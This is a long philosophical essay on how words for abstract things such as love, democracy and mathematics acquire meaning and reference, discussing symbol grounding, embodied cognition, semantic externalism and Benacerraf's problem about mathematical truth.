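1. A child learns to recite "one, two, three, four" as a list of sounds, much like a nursery rhyme.
2. Over many months the child learns what "one" means, then "two", then "three", by matching each to a small group of objects.
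3. The child notices that each move along the list goes with one more object, and extends this to the rest of the list.

Lance Rips and colleagues objected that the third step assumes what it should explain. The child's evidence also fits a number system that runs up to some large number and then starts again, like the hours on a clock. To rule that out, the child would already have to know that numbers never loop. Even if Carey is right, her account explains only number concepts, while the concept of mathematics also covers geometry and proof, and most people acquire it at school. Infants' knowledge of agents may be a starting point for thinking about love, but no core system deals with governments, so people must build the concept of democracy largely from what others tell them.

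### Words defined by other words

The cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad has a simple account of how that building could work. In 1990 he described the symbol grounding problem. Someone who looks up a word in a dictionary finds more words, and if none of them connects to anything except other words, the search never ends. According to *Meaning and understanding in large language models* (2023), Harnad's solution began with two kinds of sensory representation. Some are copies of what reaches the senses, and others keep only the features that distinguish one category from another. These ground a basic set of words, which people can combine to ground the rest, a process called indirect grounding. For example, a child who has learned "horse" and "stripes" from examples can learn "zebra" by hearing that it is a horse with stripes.

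In *Language Writ Large*, Harnad (2024) argues that a definition is grounded if every content word in it is grounded (content words are nouns, verbs and the like, as opposed to "if" and "the"). Critics often give "democracy" as an example of a word that nobody could ground in the senses. On Harnad's account, people don't have to perceive democracy to ground the word, as long as they can trace the words that define it, step by step, back to words they learned from experience.

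In *The Latent Structure of Dictionaries*, Vincent-Lamarre, Blondin Massé and colleagues (2014) calculated how many words a person would have to learn from experience to learn the rest from definitions. They drew each of four English dictionaries as a network, with an arrow from every defining word to the word it defines. They then removed the words that define nothing else, and repeated this until there were none left to remove. The remaining words, about a tenth of the dictionary, are called the kernel and can define everything else. But a learner doesn't need to know the whole kernel. If a dictionary defines "big" as "large" and "large" as "big", a learner needs to know only one of them already. A set of known words is enough if it includes at least one word from every such circle, so the researchers looked for the smallest set that does.

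| Dictionary | Words analysed | Kernel | Smallest defining set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cambridge | 25,132 | 2,241 | 373 |
| Longman | 31,026 | 2,326 | 452 |
| Merriam-Webster | 91,388 | 10,955 | 1,396 |
| WordNet | 85,195 | 9,802 | 1,094 |

The smallest sets make up about 1.5 percent of each dictionary. The figures for the two larger dictionaries are close estimates because the smallest sets are so hard to find. Each dictionary also has a huge number of different smallest sets, so no particular list of words is the foundation of English.

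The figures are weaker evidence about human minds than they may seem. The researchers used only the first meaning of each word and ignored grammar, so they treated each definition as an unordered collection of words. They also did not study how people learn. The defining words are not all concrete ones like "horse". In the largest part of the kernel, words are on average about as concrete as those in the dictionary at large, though people learn them younger. *Hidden Structure and Function in the Lexicon* (Picard, Lord and colleagues, 2013), an earlier study by the same group, found that the smallest sets were more concrete than the rest. It also found that the outer part of the kernel was more abstract, whereas the later study found it more concrete. In *Approaching the Source of Symbol Grounding with Confluent Reductions*, Goulet, Blondin Massé and Abdenbi (2025) analysed eight dictionaries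 and turned each definition into a diagram of its meaning. As they shrank these networks, the remaining words were more abstract and were ones that people learn younger. They saw no clear trend with ordinary word networks.

If some of the basic words are abstract, people have to learn those from experience too. Vincent-Lamarre and colleagues think this is possible. Their example is *Schadenfreude*, which means glee at another's misfortune. Parents can teach "glee" by pointing to somebody who looks gleeful and has reason to be, and illustrate "another" and "misfortune" with examples.

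*The Vector Grounding Problem* (2023) argues that Harnad's starting point, sensory representations, does not solve the grounding problem. This seems plausible, because a stored image of a horse needs something to make it an image of horses, just as the word "horse" does. Even if the basic words are grounded, a definition built from them may be vague. A person can understand every word of "government by the people" and still not know whether it covers a state that jails candidates.

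### Testing indirect grounding with pictures and text

Utsumi tested whether indirect grounding describes people's concepts better than its rivals do. The target was a set of human ratings collected by the neuroscientist Jeffrey Binder and colleagues. People had rated each word from 0 to 6 on 65 attributes, including colour, touch, taste, movements of the arms and legs, social content, and emotions such as happiness and fear, which gave each word a profile of 65 numbers. Utsumi used 533 of the 535 rated words.

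Utsumi then trained a small neural network to predict a word's profile from text and picture data. For the text data, a standard program turned each word into a list of 300 numbers that reflected which words occur near it in about 560 million words of American English. For the picture data, Utsumi took the 20 most relevant images for each word on the photo site Flickr and had an image-recognition program summarise them. The most important comparison was between two ways of assigning picture data to abstract words. In the direct version, "love" got the summary of photos that users had tagged "love". In the indirect version, it got the average of the summaries for concrete words close to it in the text data, such as "kiss", "mother" and "wedding".

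Utsumi scored each version by the correlation between predicted and actual profiles, where 1 would be perfect. These are the averages for the 116 most abstract words:

- text with indirect pictures, .772
- text with direct pictures, .764
- text with pictures for concrete words only, as in dual coding, .762
- text alone, .755
- indirect pictures alone, .626
- direct pictures alone, .536

The indirect version beat every other version by a statistically reliable margin, as Harnad's account would suggest, but it beat text alone by only .017. Text carried most of the information about how people rate abstract words, including ratings of sight and touch. The gains came mainly from words for social matters and for time and space. For example, the program drew on pictures of dinners and sunsets for "evening". Words such as "truth" gained little, and emotion words, a group that includes "love", gained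 nothing. Utsumi suggests that ordinary text already reflects emotional information, or that people ground emotion words directly in their feelings. The experiment cannot distinguish between these explanations, because it used pictures but no data about feelings.

A study of people also supports indirect grounding. Fritz Günther and colleagues, whose work Utsumi reports, taught participants invented concepts through text alone, some involving things high up and others things low down. Participants then responded faster to sentences about a concept when their hand movement matched its height, although they had never seen an example. So a purely verbal description can link a new word to bodily movement. But height is especially easy to connect with movement, and the same might not be true of justice or democracy.

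### What "love" contains

Love seems to have every kind of content that these theories propose. The bodily part includes touch, kissing, and inner sensations such as a racing heart. The emotional part includes joy and fear of loss. The social part includes caring for somebody and trusting them. The linguistic part includes the words that tend to appear near "love" in text and metaphors that describe love as a journey, such as a couple being at a crossroads.

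The studies suggest that some of these ingredients matter more than others. In the 1980s the psychologist Beverley Fehr asked Canadian students to list features of love, and had others rate how central each was. Trust and caring came near the top, and a racing heart came much lower. This fits prototype theory, in which a concept's features differ in weight. It fits less well with accounts based on bodily feeling, although people may find trust easier to put into words than the feeling of being in love.

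Yao and colleagues used the speed at which people recognise words to look for social and emotional components in the words' meanings. They separated social words such as "friendship", "childhood" and "betrayal" from emotional ones such as "happiness" and "anger". "Love" could belong to either group. In each trial, a Chinese student saw a picture for a fifth of a second and then decided whether a string of characters was a real word.

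In the first experiment, with 33 students in the analysis, the words were social. Students recognised positive words in 578 milliseconds on average after a matching social scene, such as boys having a snowball fight before "childhood", compared with 588 after a neutral picture and 602 after a happy face or gesture that did not match. The pictures made no difference for negative words. This difference in the pictures' effect on positive and negative words had a partial eta squared of 0.11, meaning that it accounted for about a tenth of the variation that other factors in the design left unexplained. In the second experiment, 39 students saw emotional words. They recognised positive ones about 25 milliseconds faster after a matching face than after a social scene, and the pictures again made no difference for negative words.

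Yao and colleagues' results do not establish their conclusion that social experience is part of social concepts and that emotional concepts depend on it less. They had chosen the pictures by asking other students to name them, so the scene shown before "childhood" was one that people already called "childhood". The mismatched pictures had little to do with the words. The results show only that a picture that makes people think of a word helps them recognise it. Fodor could accept this, because papers in a folder can help someone find the folder. A theory on which social experience is part of the concept of betrayal should also explain why pictures of betrayal had no effect.

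People's judgments about particular cases may tell us more about the concept of love than reaction times do. Imagine a mother with severe depression who feels nothing for her baby for several weeks, but gets up every night to feed it and would be desperate if it fell ill. Most people would probably say that she still loves the baby. If the concept of love were mainly a record of bodily feelings, they ought to hesitate. Their answer is easy to explain if love is a lasting attachment that usually produces warm feelings but can survive without them. Feelings may still affect how people learn the word and what comes to mind when they hear it.

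Unlike with love, feelings and inner sensations hardly matter to the concept of democracy, and pictures of ballot boxes fit sham elections as well as real ones. People learn most of what they know about democracy through words, which makes indirect grounding and Borghi's account more plausible here than Barsalou's. Baggio and Murphy's description of concepts as organising bodily states therefore suits their example of love much better than their example of democracy.

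### Is bodily activity part of the concept?

When people hear "kick", areas of the brain that control the legs become active. Fuchs cites a study in which verbs such as "give" and "take" activated the left premotor cortex, which prepares movements of the right hand, in right-handed people, and the right premotor cortex in left-handed people. The brain's response to these verbs therefore depends on the hearer's body. Another study found motor activity even for abstract phrases such as "to grasp a notion".

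None of this shows that the activity is part of the concept. Bradford Mahon and Alfonso Caramazza compared it to the salivation of Pavlov's dogs. The dogs reliably salivated when they heard a bell, but salivating was not part of how they recognised the bell. Similarly, a person might first understand "kick", and activity might then spread to the motor system. Marina Bedny, in work that Reinboth and Farkaš discuss, offers a related explanation of the brain scans. The active areas respond differently to verbs and nouns, which suggests that they process grammar or the idea of an event rather than movement itself.

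One reply appeals to causal evidence. Buccino and Colagè (2022), in *Grounding abstract concepts and beliefs into experience*, cite studies, some of them of patients with Parkinson's disease or other brain damage, in which problems with movement accompanied problems in understanding words for actions or graspable objects. This is better evidence than a brain scan because it suggests that the motor system contributes to understanding these words. But a person who is slower to understand "kick" has not lost the concept, and Buccino and Colagè admit that the evidence for abstract words is less clear.

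Buccino and Colagè propose that abstract words differ from concrete ones only in that the experiences behind them are more complex, involving more senses and more parts of the body and building up over a lifetime. They cite a 2021 analysis of many brain-imaging studies, in which abstract and concrete words activated largely the same areas, including the left motor cortex. Abstract words produced more activity in Broca's area, in the left frontal lobe. Hybrid theorists see this as a sign of verbal processing, since Broca's area is a classic language region. Buccino and Colagè answer that it also responds when people watch or imagine actions. The scans are consistent with both views, so they are not evidence for one over the other.

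Mazzuca and colleagues reply with a more modest claim, that activity in the sensory and motor systems comes and goes with the task and context. They accept that researchers still disagree about whether this activity is essential to meaning. Borghi allows that people may store a concept partly in sensory form yet use the word without re-enacting anything. This accounts for the mixed results but makes the theory hard to refute, because neither the presence nor the absence of bodily activity would count against it.

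Friedrich and colleagues see the same weakness in their own field. They argue that pointing to bodily systems does little more than correlate brain states with behaviour, and that the leading theories are too elaborate to test properly. They recommend keeping only two ideas: that people represent a concept by reactivating mental states they had when they experienced it, and that people use concrete representations to think about abstract things. They say that central parts of this may be wrong, and that refuting it would be progress.

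Fuchs makes a stronger claim, that the body is constitutive of concepts, meaning that they could not be what they are without it. Fuchs argues from how people learn concepts to what those concepts contain. On this view, a child who had never sat at a table could not form the concept of a table, because pictures do not show what tables are for, and abstract concepts grow out of concrete ones through metaphor and social life. But what a person needs in order to learn a concept need not be part of that concept. Many children learn to add on their fingers, but fingers are not part of addition. Fuchs needs a further reason to think that the body remains part of a concept once a person has learned it, and the brain scans do not provide one.

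People who lack the relevant experience are a better test. Bedny and colleagues found that people blind from birth judge the similarities among verbs such as "peek" and "stare" much as sighted people do, so it seems possible to learn a good deal about seeing from language and other people. Similarly, plenty of people who have never voted or lived in a democracy understand the word "democracy". The test may be harder to run for love, because it may be hard to find people who understand the word but have never loved anyone.

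## The case that social words refer to things in the world

A person can use a word to refer to something they know very little about, and externalists base their case on this. If it is true of "democracy", people with limited or conflicting concepts of democracy can still be talking about the same form of government.

### Twin Earth and the patient with arthritis

In 1975 Putnam asked readers to imagine Twin Earth, a planet just like Earth except that the clear liquid in its rivers and taps is a chemical called XYZ instead of H₂O. People there call the liquid "water". In 1750 nobody on either planet knew the chemistry, so a person on Earth and their counterpart on Twin Earth could have had the same beliefs about what they called water. Putnam held that they were still referring to different liquids. If he is right, what is in a speaker's head does not determine what "water" refers to.

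Putnam thought the same about gold. Cohnitz and Haukioja, in *Variation in Natural Kind Concepts*, quote his example of a metal that nobody in Archimedes' day could have distinguished from gold, though modern tests can. In Putnam's view, the Greek word for gold never covered this metal, although the Greeks would have applied the word to it.

Chomsky's objections about tea and tap water do not affect Putnam's elm example, because that example concerns a speaker's reliance on other people, while Twin Earth concerns the speaker's physical surroundings.

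Tyler Burge argued in 1979 that what a person is talking about depends partly on how other people use words. In his example, a man has had arthritis in his wrists and ankles for years and knows a good deal about it. One day his thigh hurts, and he tells his doctor that the arthritis has spread there. The doctor explains that arthritis affects only the joints. The man accepts this and asks what is wrong with his thigh. Burge then imagines the same man, with the same body and history, in a community that differs only in that doctors also use "arthritis" for ailments of the thigh. There his remark is true, and it is about a broader category of ailments than arthritis.

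An internalist can answer that the patient had a private concept covering ailments in both joints and thighs, and gave it up when he learned how doctors use the word "arthritis". But then his earlier remark that he had arthritis in his wrists was not quite about arthritis either, which is hard to believe.

Burge extended the argument to "contract", which matters more here because contracts have no hidden chemistry and exist only through human practices. Someone who believes that only written agreements are contracts might agree by phone to paint a neighbour's fence, change her mind, and sincerely say that there was no contract. If the courts where she lives enforce spoken agreements of this kind, she is wrong, because her word covers an agreement that her own concept excludes.

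### Objective types and paradigm terms

Sally Haslanger argues in *What Are We Talking About?* (2005) that externalism can apply to social words because it requires only objective types, not natural kinds. An objective type is a group of things that really have something in common, and such groups exist in society as well as in nature. On her view, which she calls objective type externalism, people fix a word's meaning by pointing to clear examples, or in some other way, and implicitly extend the word to everything of the same type, even if they can't say what makes something a member.

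This suggests a method for studying "democracy", which Haslanger lists among the words it suits. Researchers collect clear cases and then use history and social science to find out what unites them, much as chemists found out what unites samples of water. The answer may surprise the people who use the word. Haslanger describes a school that officially counts any pupil who arrives after the 8:25 bell as "tardy". On Wednesdays her son's teacher did not hand in the attendance sheet until after the first period, so her son told her that nobody was ever tardy on Wednesdays. Haslanger calls the publicly stated idea the manifest concept and the one that guides practice the operative concept. Similarly, a government might say that a democracy is any state where the people hold power, but in practice call only its allies democracies.

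In *Social Kinds, Conceptual Analysis, and the Operative Concept*, Diaz-Leon (2012) objects that the arguments about natural kinds do not show that ordinary people's intuitions about social kinds are irrelevant. The objection is fair, because people who readily defer to chemists about what water is may not defer to political scientists about what democracy is.

Christian Nimtz reaches a similar view from the way people introduce words. Nimtz (2017), in *Paradigm Terms*, argues that the features philosophers thought special to natural kind words belong to a wider class. A paradigm term has two ingredients, a relation R and a set of actual examples O, and it applies to anything that stands in R to the examples. His illustration, on a page of Bielefeld University, is "one metre long", which people once set to apply to anything of the same length as a certain metal bar in Paris. Three conditions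 define the class:

- **Relationally determined.** The word applies to a thing because of how that thing is related to something else. A plank is one metre long because it matches the bar.
- **Object-involving.** Particular objects help to fix what the word applies to. Here it is that very bar.
- **Actuality-dependent.** What counts is how those objects really are. If we imagine a world in which the bar is longer, a plank in that world is one metre long if it matches the bar's length in our world.

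"Water" also meets the three conditions. The relation is "is the same liquid as", and the examples are the stuff in our rivers. The metre meets the conditions even though it is a human invention, so they do not restrict the class to natural things.

As part of its case that language models' words refer, Koch's *Babbling Stochastic Parrots?* combines Haslanger's and Nimtz's accounts to argue that causal theories of reference also apply to words such as "money", "woman" and "point guard", a position in basketball. Koch does not test these words one by one, but "money" looks promising. The early examples were things like silver coins, and the relation that makes other things money might be "plays the same role in exchange as". Economists can describe that role, since people accept money in payment because they expect others to accept it from them. Money also turned out to include more than the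 early examples, as most of it today consists of bank deposits, which are not physical objects. A merchant who insisted that only coins were money could have been mistaken, just as Archimedes could have been mistaken about gold.

### What the Athenians attached the word to

When the word *dēmokratia*, a compound of the Greek words for "people" and "power", appeared, Athens already had a government for it to name. The council of 500, which prepared business for the Athenian Assembly, existed by about 500 BC, decades before the word's oldest surviving uses. Cappelen (2023), in *The Concept of Democracy*, uses the historian Alan Ryan's description of that government. The Assembly made the laws, decided policy and acted as a court, and its decisions could be appealed only to a later meeting. Some 40,000 men were entitled to attend. Council members were chosen by lot and served for a year. Women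 and slaves had no part in the government, and citizens were only about a tenth of the population.

The government of Athens was at once rule by citizens in person, rule by majority vote, and rule by a tenth of the population over the rest, so it is not obvious which type it exemplifies. Elections were not its most typical feature, and Aristotle reports the view that choosing officials by lot is democratic, whereas electing them is oligarchic. Cappelen observes that admirers of democracy tend to treat the attractive features of Athens as essential, while critics tend to choose the unattractive ones. Plato thought the striking thing about democracy was its instability, which he expected to end in tyranny.

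By the eighteenth century, the word "democracy" had a bad reputation. James Madison called democracies "spectacles of turbulence and contention", and John Adams thought that they always destroyed themselves. Yet many people now regard the United States, which both men helped to found, as a model democracy. According to Ryan, they used "democracy" for what we call direct democracy. Cappelen replies that the word's meaning must then have changed, although speakers never decided to change it. Alternatively, Madison and Adams meant what we mean and were wrong to think that a democracy had to be direct. But then an externalist has to explain why they were mistaken and we are not.

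A word's reference can change without anyone deciding to change it. The philosopher Gareth Evans gave the example of "turkey", which English speakers first used for the guinea fowl, a bird that reached western Europe through Turkey. They later applied the word to the American bird, and eventually most of what they associated with it came from that bird. Evans thought the word referred to neither bird during the changeover. "Democracy" could have shifted similarly as people came to learn the word from examples such as France, Norway and the United States, though Cappelen thinks it never completed the change.

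Bach, writing mainly about gender, would replace objective types with kinds whose members share a historical lineage. This would make it even harder to treat democracy as a single type. Today's parliaments grew out of councils that medieval kings summoned, not out of the Athenian Assembly, so Norway and ancient Athens would not share a lineage, even though both are called democracies.

### Is "democracy" a paradigm term?

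"Democracy" is partly relationally determined. People judge doubtful cases by comparing them with clear ones, for example by asking whether a country is run more like Norway or more like North Korea. But "has the same form of government as" is a much looser relation than "has the same length as". People can check with a ruler whether a plank is as long as the bar, while comparing governments requires them to decide which similarities count.

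We can more easily test whether the word is object-involving. Suppose historians discover that a single family secretly rigged every vote and every lottery in Athens. If Athens set the standard for "democracy" as the metre bar does for "one metre long", we should conclude that democracy is, and always was, rule by a secret family. Almost everyone would instead say that Athens had not been a democracy after all. The same is true of modern examples. If secret families turned out to run Norway, Canada and every other supposed democracy, people would conclude that there had never been one. By contrast, if all the samples of gold turned out to have a different atomic number from the one in the textbooks, they would still be gold.

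The same case counts against actuality-dependence. If XYZ had been in our rivers, the word "water" would have applied to XYZ in every situation we can imagine. What "democracy" applies to does not depend on its examples in this way, because after the discovery about Athens, people would stop calling Athens a democracy and otherwise use the word as before. They seem to apply it according to a description, roughly that the people really do hold power.

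These tests suggest that the strongest form of externalism does not extend to "democracy", which is not on Koch's list. But a word can be about the world without being a paradigm term. "Bachelor" has an ordinary definition, and it is still true of men, not of concepts. A realist about democracy needs to claim only that the word is true of some governments, and can accept that a description mostly determines which ones.

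### Oxygen in the history of "water"

In *Language Models and Externalism*, Ostertag gives a general reason why a word's history cannot fix its reference by itself. He starts from the idea that an explanation shows why one thing happened and not another. Only people with untreated syphilis develop paresis, a form of paralysis, and only about one in ten of them do. If John has paresis and José and Maryan do not, we can explain the difference by the fact that only John had untreated syphilis. This works because untreated syphilis is a difference maker, something present in John's history and absent from theirs.

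Mandelkern and Linzen suggest that "water" refers to H₂O on Earth because H₂O was in the word's history. Ostertag argues as follows:

1. This explains why "water" refers to H₂O and not to XYZ, since there was never any XYZ on Earth.
2. But a theory of reference should also explain why "water" refers to H₂O and not to oxygen.
3. Wherever there was H₂O in the history of the word, there was oxygen too, because H₂O contains it.
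4. So the presence of H₂O in the word's history is not a difference maker, and history alone does not explain what "water" refers to.

Adding an initial naming does not help, because any sample that the first speakers named also contained oxygen. Simply deferring to chemists does not help either, because they are in the presence of oxygen whenever they are in the presence of H₂O. An externalist could reply that chemists use "water" only for pure samples of H₂O, but chemists also ask for a glass of water at lunch, so ordinary speakers would have to defer only to chemists' scientific usage. Ostertag doubts that an externalist can explain this selective deference without mentioning speakers' beliefs or intentions. Chemists' use of the word varies even in the laboratory. A chemist who wants a warm water bath will take ordinary water, while one running an isotope-sensitive experiment may need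 a more precisely specified sample.

A critic could reject step 2 by saying that a theory need not answer every such comparison. Ostertag replies that once everyone knows that oxygen was present too, "because the word traces back to H₂O" no longer explains anything. This seems right, but he leaves open the possibility that history and speakers' intentions together fix reference.

"Democracy" has the same problem, but worse. Athenians applied the word to their own city, which had majority voting, an assembly and some elections, and which excluded women and slaves. We can't tell from the chain of later uses which of these features the word referred to.

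One reply is to look at what the Greeks did not call a democracy. Sparta also had a citizen assembly and elected some officials, yet Greek writers usually classed it as an oligarchy or a mixed government. Excluding women and slaves did not distinguish democracies either, since oligarchies did the same. Athens differed in that poor citizens shared power on the same terms as rich ones. This criterion is fairly definite, and Norway meets it too. But it relies on the distinctions Greek speakers had in mind, so the reply no longer appeals to history alone. It also tells us little about representative government, since the Greeks had little experience of elected parliaments.

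Deference to experts works well for "contract", because courts decide which agreements are binding, but there is no such authority for "democracy". Cappelen points out that people disagree about who the experts are, and that the academic experts disagree about the definition. Cappelen and Deutsch argue in *Reference Without Deference* that speakers can share content without deferring to anyone. If they are right, "democracy" can have a referent without experts, but something else must still determine what it is.

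Facts about the world might help determine which of several candidates a word refers to. David Lewis proposed that words tend to refer to the more natural candidates, those that mark real divisions between things. Cappelen denies that there is a natural candidate for "democracy", given how much groups differ in size, purpose and procedure. An externalist can answer that a type only needs to help explain something. The economist Amartya Sen argued that no functioning democracy with a free press has ever had a major famine, because rulers who face voters and newspapers have strong reasons to prevent one. If he is right, governments whose rulers can really lose office form a type worth naming, which excludes states that jail the leading opposition candidates.

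Cappelen concludes that "democracy" most likely has no meaning. To give it one, he says, speakers would have had to settle which decisions a group must make democratically, how many, by what procedure and in what social setting, and they have not. In Norway, for example, judges decide cases and a few managers run an enormous state investment fund, and speakers have not settled how many such exceptions a democracy can have. But a word can have clear cases without an exact threshold, just as a cloud can exist without an exact edge. Cappelen would reply that open thresholds are not the only problem, because he wants one account that covers families and university departments as well as states. Even so, his argument is better evidence that "democracy" is indeterminate in many cases than that it is meaningless in all of them.

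### Real kinds that depend on people's minds

Baggio and Murphy's contrast between things in the world and concepts may be a false one for social words, since many social things exist only because people think in certain ways.

The philosopher John Searle gave the standard account in the 1990s. A piece of paper counts as a ten-pound note because people collectively accept that paper issued in a certain way has that status. If everyone permanently stopped accepting this, the paper would still exist but would no longer be money. Yet whether there is a ten-pound note in a drawer does not depend on what any one person thinks. So without minds there would be no money, but the word "money" refers to what is in the drawer or the bank account, not to anyone's concept of money.

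Something can be real even if it depends on minds. Haslanger (2015) discusses cockapoos, dogs that breeders produce by crossing cocker spaniels with poodles. One can accept that cockapoos exist because of people's preferences and still hold that they are fully real. They also explain things, such as their owners' moods.

Social kinds depend on people in different ways. Haslanger (2020) distinguishes being a sheriff, which people define by stipulation, from being an "urban pioneer", a label that researchers use to explain how city districts become expensive. Similarly, Amie Thomasson argued against Searle that a recession can happen in a society where nobody has the idea of one, so people can discover recessions much as they discover diseases. But when a community sets the conditions for a status, its members cannot all be wrong about those conditions.

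Democracy seems to combine the two. Elections, votes and offices exist only under rules that people accept, as contracts do. But whether officials count the votes honestly, or whether the opposition can campaign, does not depend on what most people believe. A ruler who fooled the whole population into believing it lived in a democracy would not have created one. This explains the result of the rigged-lottery test. People could discover that every supposed democracy was a sham, but it is much harder to see how they could discover that democracy itself had always been rule by a secret family.

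Democracy may also resemble justice. Haslanger says we cannot judge a theory of justice by the facts alone. If that is partly true of democracy, we could learn a great deal from social science about how governments work without settling which of them deserve to be called democracies.

### What makes a word reach outside the head

Externalists and internalists disagree about whether a word's reference depends on facts outside the speaker. In *Meta-Externalism vs Meta-Internalism in the Study of Reference*, Cohnitz and Haukioja separate this question from the question of why it does or doesn't. Meta-internalists hold that the speaker's own psychological states determine whether outside facts help fix a word's reference. Someone can be an externalist about what "gold" refers to and still be a meta-internalist, and Cohnitz and Haukioja hold both views.

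Cohnitz and Haukioja compare "gold" with "bachelor". Suppose scientists found that nearly all bachelors, and a few married women, shared a certain brain structure. Nobody would start calling those women bachelors. But if a small part of what we call gold had a different atomic number from the rest, and some greenish metal had the same atomic number as most gold, they think we would reclassify both. The difference comes from how speakers are disposed to correct themselves, and neither discovery by itself dictates what they should do.

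Cohnitz and Haukioja's main argument is about communication. They describe people who speak Frenglish, which is like English except that speakers use each name for whoever fits the description they associate with it. For them "Peano" is whoever discovered the axioms, so if Dedekind discovered them, they use "Peano" to tell one another about Dedekind, and they understand one another perfectly. If some fact outside their minds made the causal theory true of their names, "Peano" would still refer to Peano. Many of their sentences would then be false, although they would convey exactly what the speakers intend and no speaker would ever want to correct them. That reference to Peano would play no part in explaining how they communicate, so Cohnitz and Haukioja conclude that reference must depend on speakers' dispositions.

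On this view, unlike Chomsky's, how a brain produces these dispositions does not affect what words mean. A Martian who used and corrected English words just as we do would mean the same things by them, whatever was in its head.

Cohnitz and Haukioja say that people may revise how they apply a word when they learn more about the things themselves, when they learn how experts use it, or when they simply think again. People readily stop calling a government a democracy when they learn that it faked its election results, but few would do so merely because a political scientist told them to. On this view, the use of "democracy" depends on outside facts about particular governments, but it depends on expert judgement much less than the use of "elm" does.

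Nobody seems to have tested this directly for "democracy", and the evidence for natural kind words is mixed. In the experiments that Cohnitz and Haukioja review, people sometimes used such words as the causal theory predicts and sometimes went by description, and some accepted pairs of sentences that appeared to contradict each other. Cohnitz and Haukioja reply that most of these experiments recorded only first reactions. One of the two remembers thinking, as a first-year student, that XYZ was water, and soon afterwards feeling that this was a mistake. They concede that this is only one possible explanation.

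The harder problem for meta-internalism is that speakers may differ in how they correct themselves. De Brabanter and Leclercq (2023), in *From Semantic Deference to Semantic Externalism to Metasemantic Disagreement*, argue that some verbal disputes arise in this way, between people who disagree, perhaps without knowing it, about what fixes a word's meaning.

Suppose an official of a one-party state calls it a democracy and never feels any need to take this back, whatever anyone tells him about elections elsewhere. According to Cohnitz and Haukioja, a person who goes on calling married men bachelors after every correction does not use "bachelor" with its standard meaning. By the same reasoning, the official is using "democracy" to refer to something else, and what he says may be true. Other externalists hold that the usage of the whole community fixes what each member's words refer to, which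 would mean that he is talking about democracy and is wrong. This second view is better if he is addressing foreign journalists, since he presumably wants them to believe that his country has what they call democracy.

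## The case that abstract words refer to abstract objects

People can check whether Norway is a democracy by watching officials count the votes there, but nobody can observe the number four. Platonists about mathematics hold that "four" still refers to an abstract object, which is neither physical nor mental. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Fictionalism in the Philosophy of Mathematics* (2008) explains that, on this view, "3 is prime" describes the number three much as "Mars is red" describes Mars. Platonists agree with Baggio and Murphy that some abstract words do not trace back to anything physical, but they deny that these words trace back to concepts instead.

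### Two readings of "mathematics"

"Mathematics" can mean a discipline, as in "Mathematics flourished in Baghdad," which is about people who wrote treatises and taught pupils. An externalist can trace the history of the word in this sense like that of any other word. English speakers took it from French and Latin, and Latin writers took it from Greeks, who used it for studies that people around them pursued. Those studies included astronomy and music, so the word no longer covers the same subjects, but its history still leads back to something people did.

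"Mathematics" can also mean what mathematicians study. The sentence "Most of mathematics is still undiscovered" is about numbers, sets and shapes, not university departments. A causal-historical chain can't lead back to these objects, because no number was present when somebody first said "four". What "mathematics" refers to in this sense depends on what words like "four" and "set" refer to, so the dispute is mostly about those words.

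One argument that mathematical words refer to abstract objects is that physical objects and ideas can't account for all of mathematics. John Stuart Mill thought that "2 + 3 = 5" was about physical objects, and meant that pushing a pile of two things together with a pile of three makes a pile of five. But mathematicians also prove that some infinite sets are larger than others, and there are no piles that large. Mathematics can't be about ideas in people's heads either, because a head holds only finitely many of them. Frege also pointed out that if numbers were ideas, each person would have a different number two.

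### Truth against knowledge

Benacerraf (1973), in *Mathematical Truth*, gave the platonist's problem its standard form. He compared two sentences:

- There are at least three large cities older than New York.
- There are at least three perfect numbers greater than 17.

Benacerraf's "Mathematical Truth" (1973) compares the sentences "There are at least three large cities older than New York" and "There are at least three perfect numbers greater than 17." A perfect number is the sum of its smaller divisors, as 28 is 1 + 2 + 4 + 7 + 14. The second sentence is true, since 28, 496 and 8,128 are all perfect. Both sentences seem to have the same form, in which at least three things of some kind stand in some relation to a named thing. The first is true because "New York" names a city and at least three large cities are older than it. If the second works the same way, "17" names a number, and numbers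 such as 28 and 496 exist. Benacerraf thought a theory of truth should treat the two sentences alike. Otherwise mathematical reasoning would need its own logic, and we would have to explain why "true" means the same thing in mathematics as elsewhere.

But Benacerraf also thought that people can know about something only if they have some causal connection with it. In his example, Hermione knows that the black object in her hand is a truffle, and the fact that it is a truffle helps to cause her belief. He accepted a causal theory of reference too, so Hermione needs a causal link even to talk about truffles. Numbers don't cause beliefs, so if "17" names a number, it is hard to see how anybody could know that 17 is prime, or refer to 17 at all.

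Some philosophers avoid this by defining mathematical truth as provability from axioms. This makes mathematical knowledge easy to explain, because people can write proofs down and check them. Benacerraf objected that the definition does not explain why provable sentences are true. We could equally call a sentence "true" if it contains an even number of horseshoes (the logical symbol for "if … then"), but that definition would have nothing to do with truth. A second problem is that, as Kurt Gödel proved, any consistent system of axioms rich enough for arithmetic, and explicit enough for a machine to check, leaves some arithmetical sentences neither provable nor refutable. If truth were provability in such a system, those sentences would be neither true nor false.

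Gödel, a platonist, proposed that people have something like a perception of sets, because the axioms of set theory "force themselves upon us as being true". Benacerraf found the comparison with perception empty without an account of how the axioms do this, whereas we can at least begin to explain how a truffle affects the eyes and fingers of the person holding it.

### Does a name need a causal link to its bearer?

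Few philosophers now accept the causal theory of knowledge that Benacerraf relied on, partly because it seems to rule out knowledge of the future. Tomorrow's sunrise, for example, has not caused anything yet. David Lewis argued that causal links matter only where things could have been otherwise. In Benacerraf's example, Hermione knows that she is holding a truffle. She might have been holding a lump of coal, so she needs some causal contact with the object to know what it is, but 17 could not have failed to be prime. This may explain why mathematicians do not need causal contact with numbers, but it does not explain why their beliefs about numbers are usually correct.

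The causal theory of reference is a weaker obstacle to platonism than it looks. As the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Benacerraf Problem of Mathematical Truth and Knowledge* points out, such theories mostly explain how a name passes from one speaker to another, and leave open how somebody first gave it. Someone could have introduced "four" by a description, as Le Verrier could have introduced "Neptune", and later speakers could have learned the word from earlier ones. But Le Verrier's description worked because Neptune was disturbing the orbits of other planets, and the number four has no effects of this kind. So the platonist still has difficulty explaining how "four" first got its reference, as with "democracy".

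Critics of platonism can also make the argument without appealing to causation. People exist entirely within space and time, and numbers, if there are any, do not, so platonists need to explain how people could know about them. Balaguer, in *A Platonist Epistemology*, answers that every mathematical object that could exist does exist. Mathematicians then need no contact with these objects, because any consistent description they write will be true of some of them. But many different collections of objects fit the description of the numbers equally well, and there may be nothing that makes one of them the numbers, in which case "four" would have no unique referent. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Balaguer thinks platonists can accept this.

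### Hume's Principle

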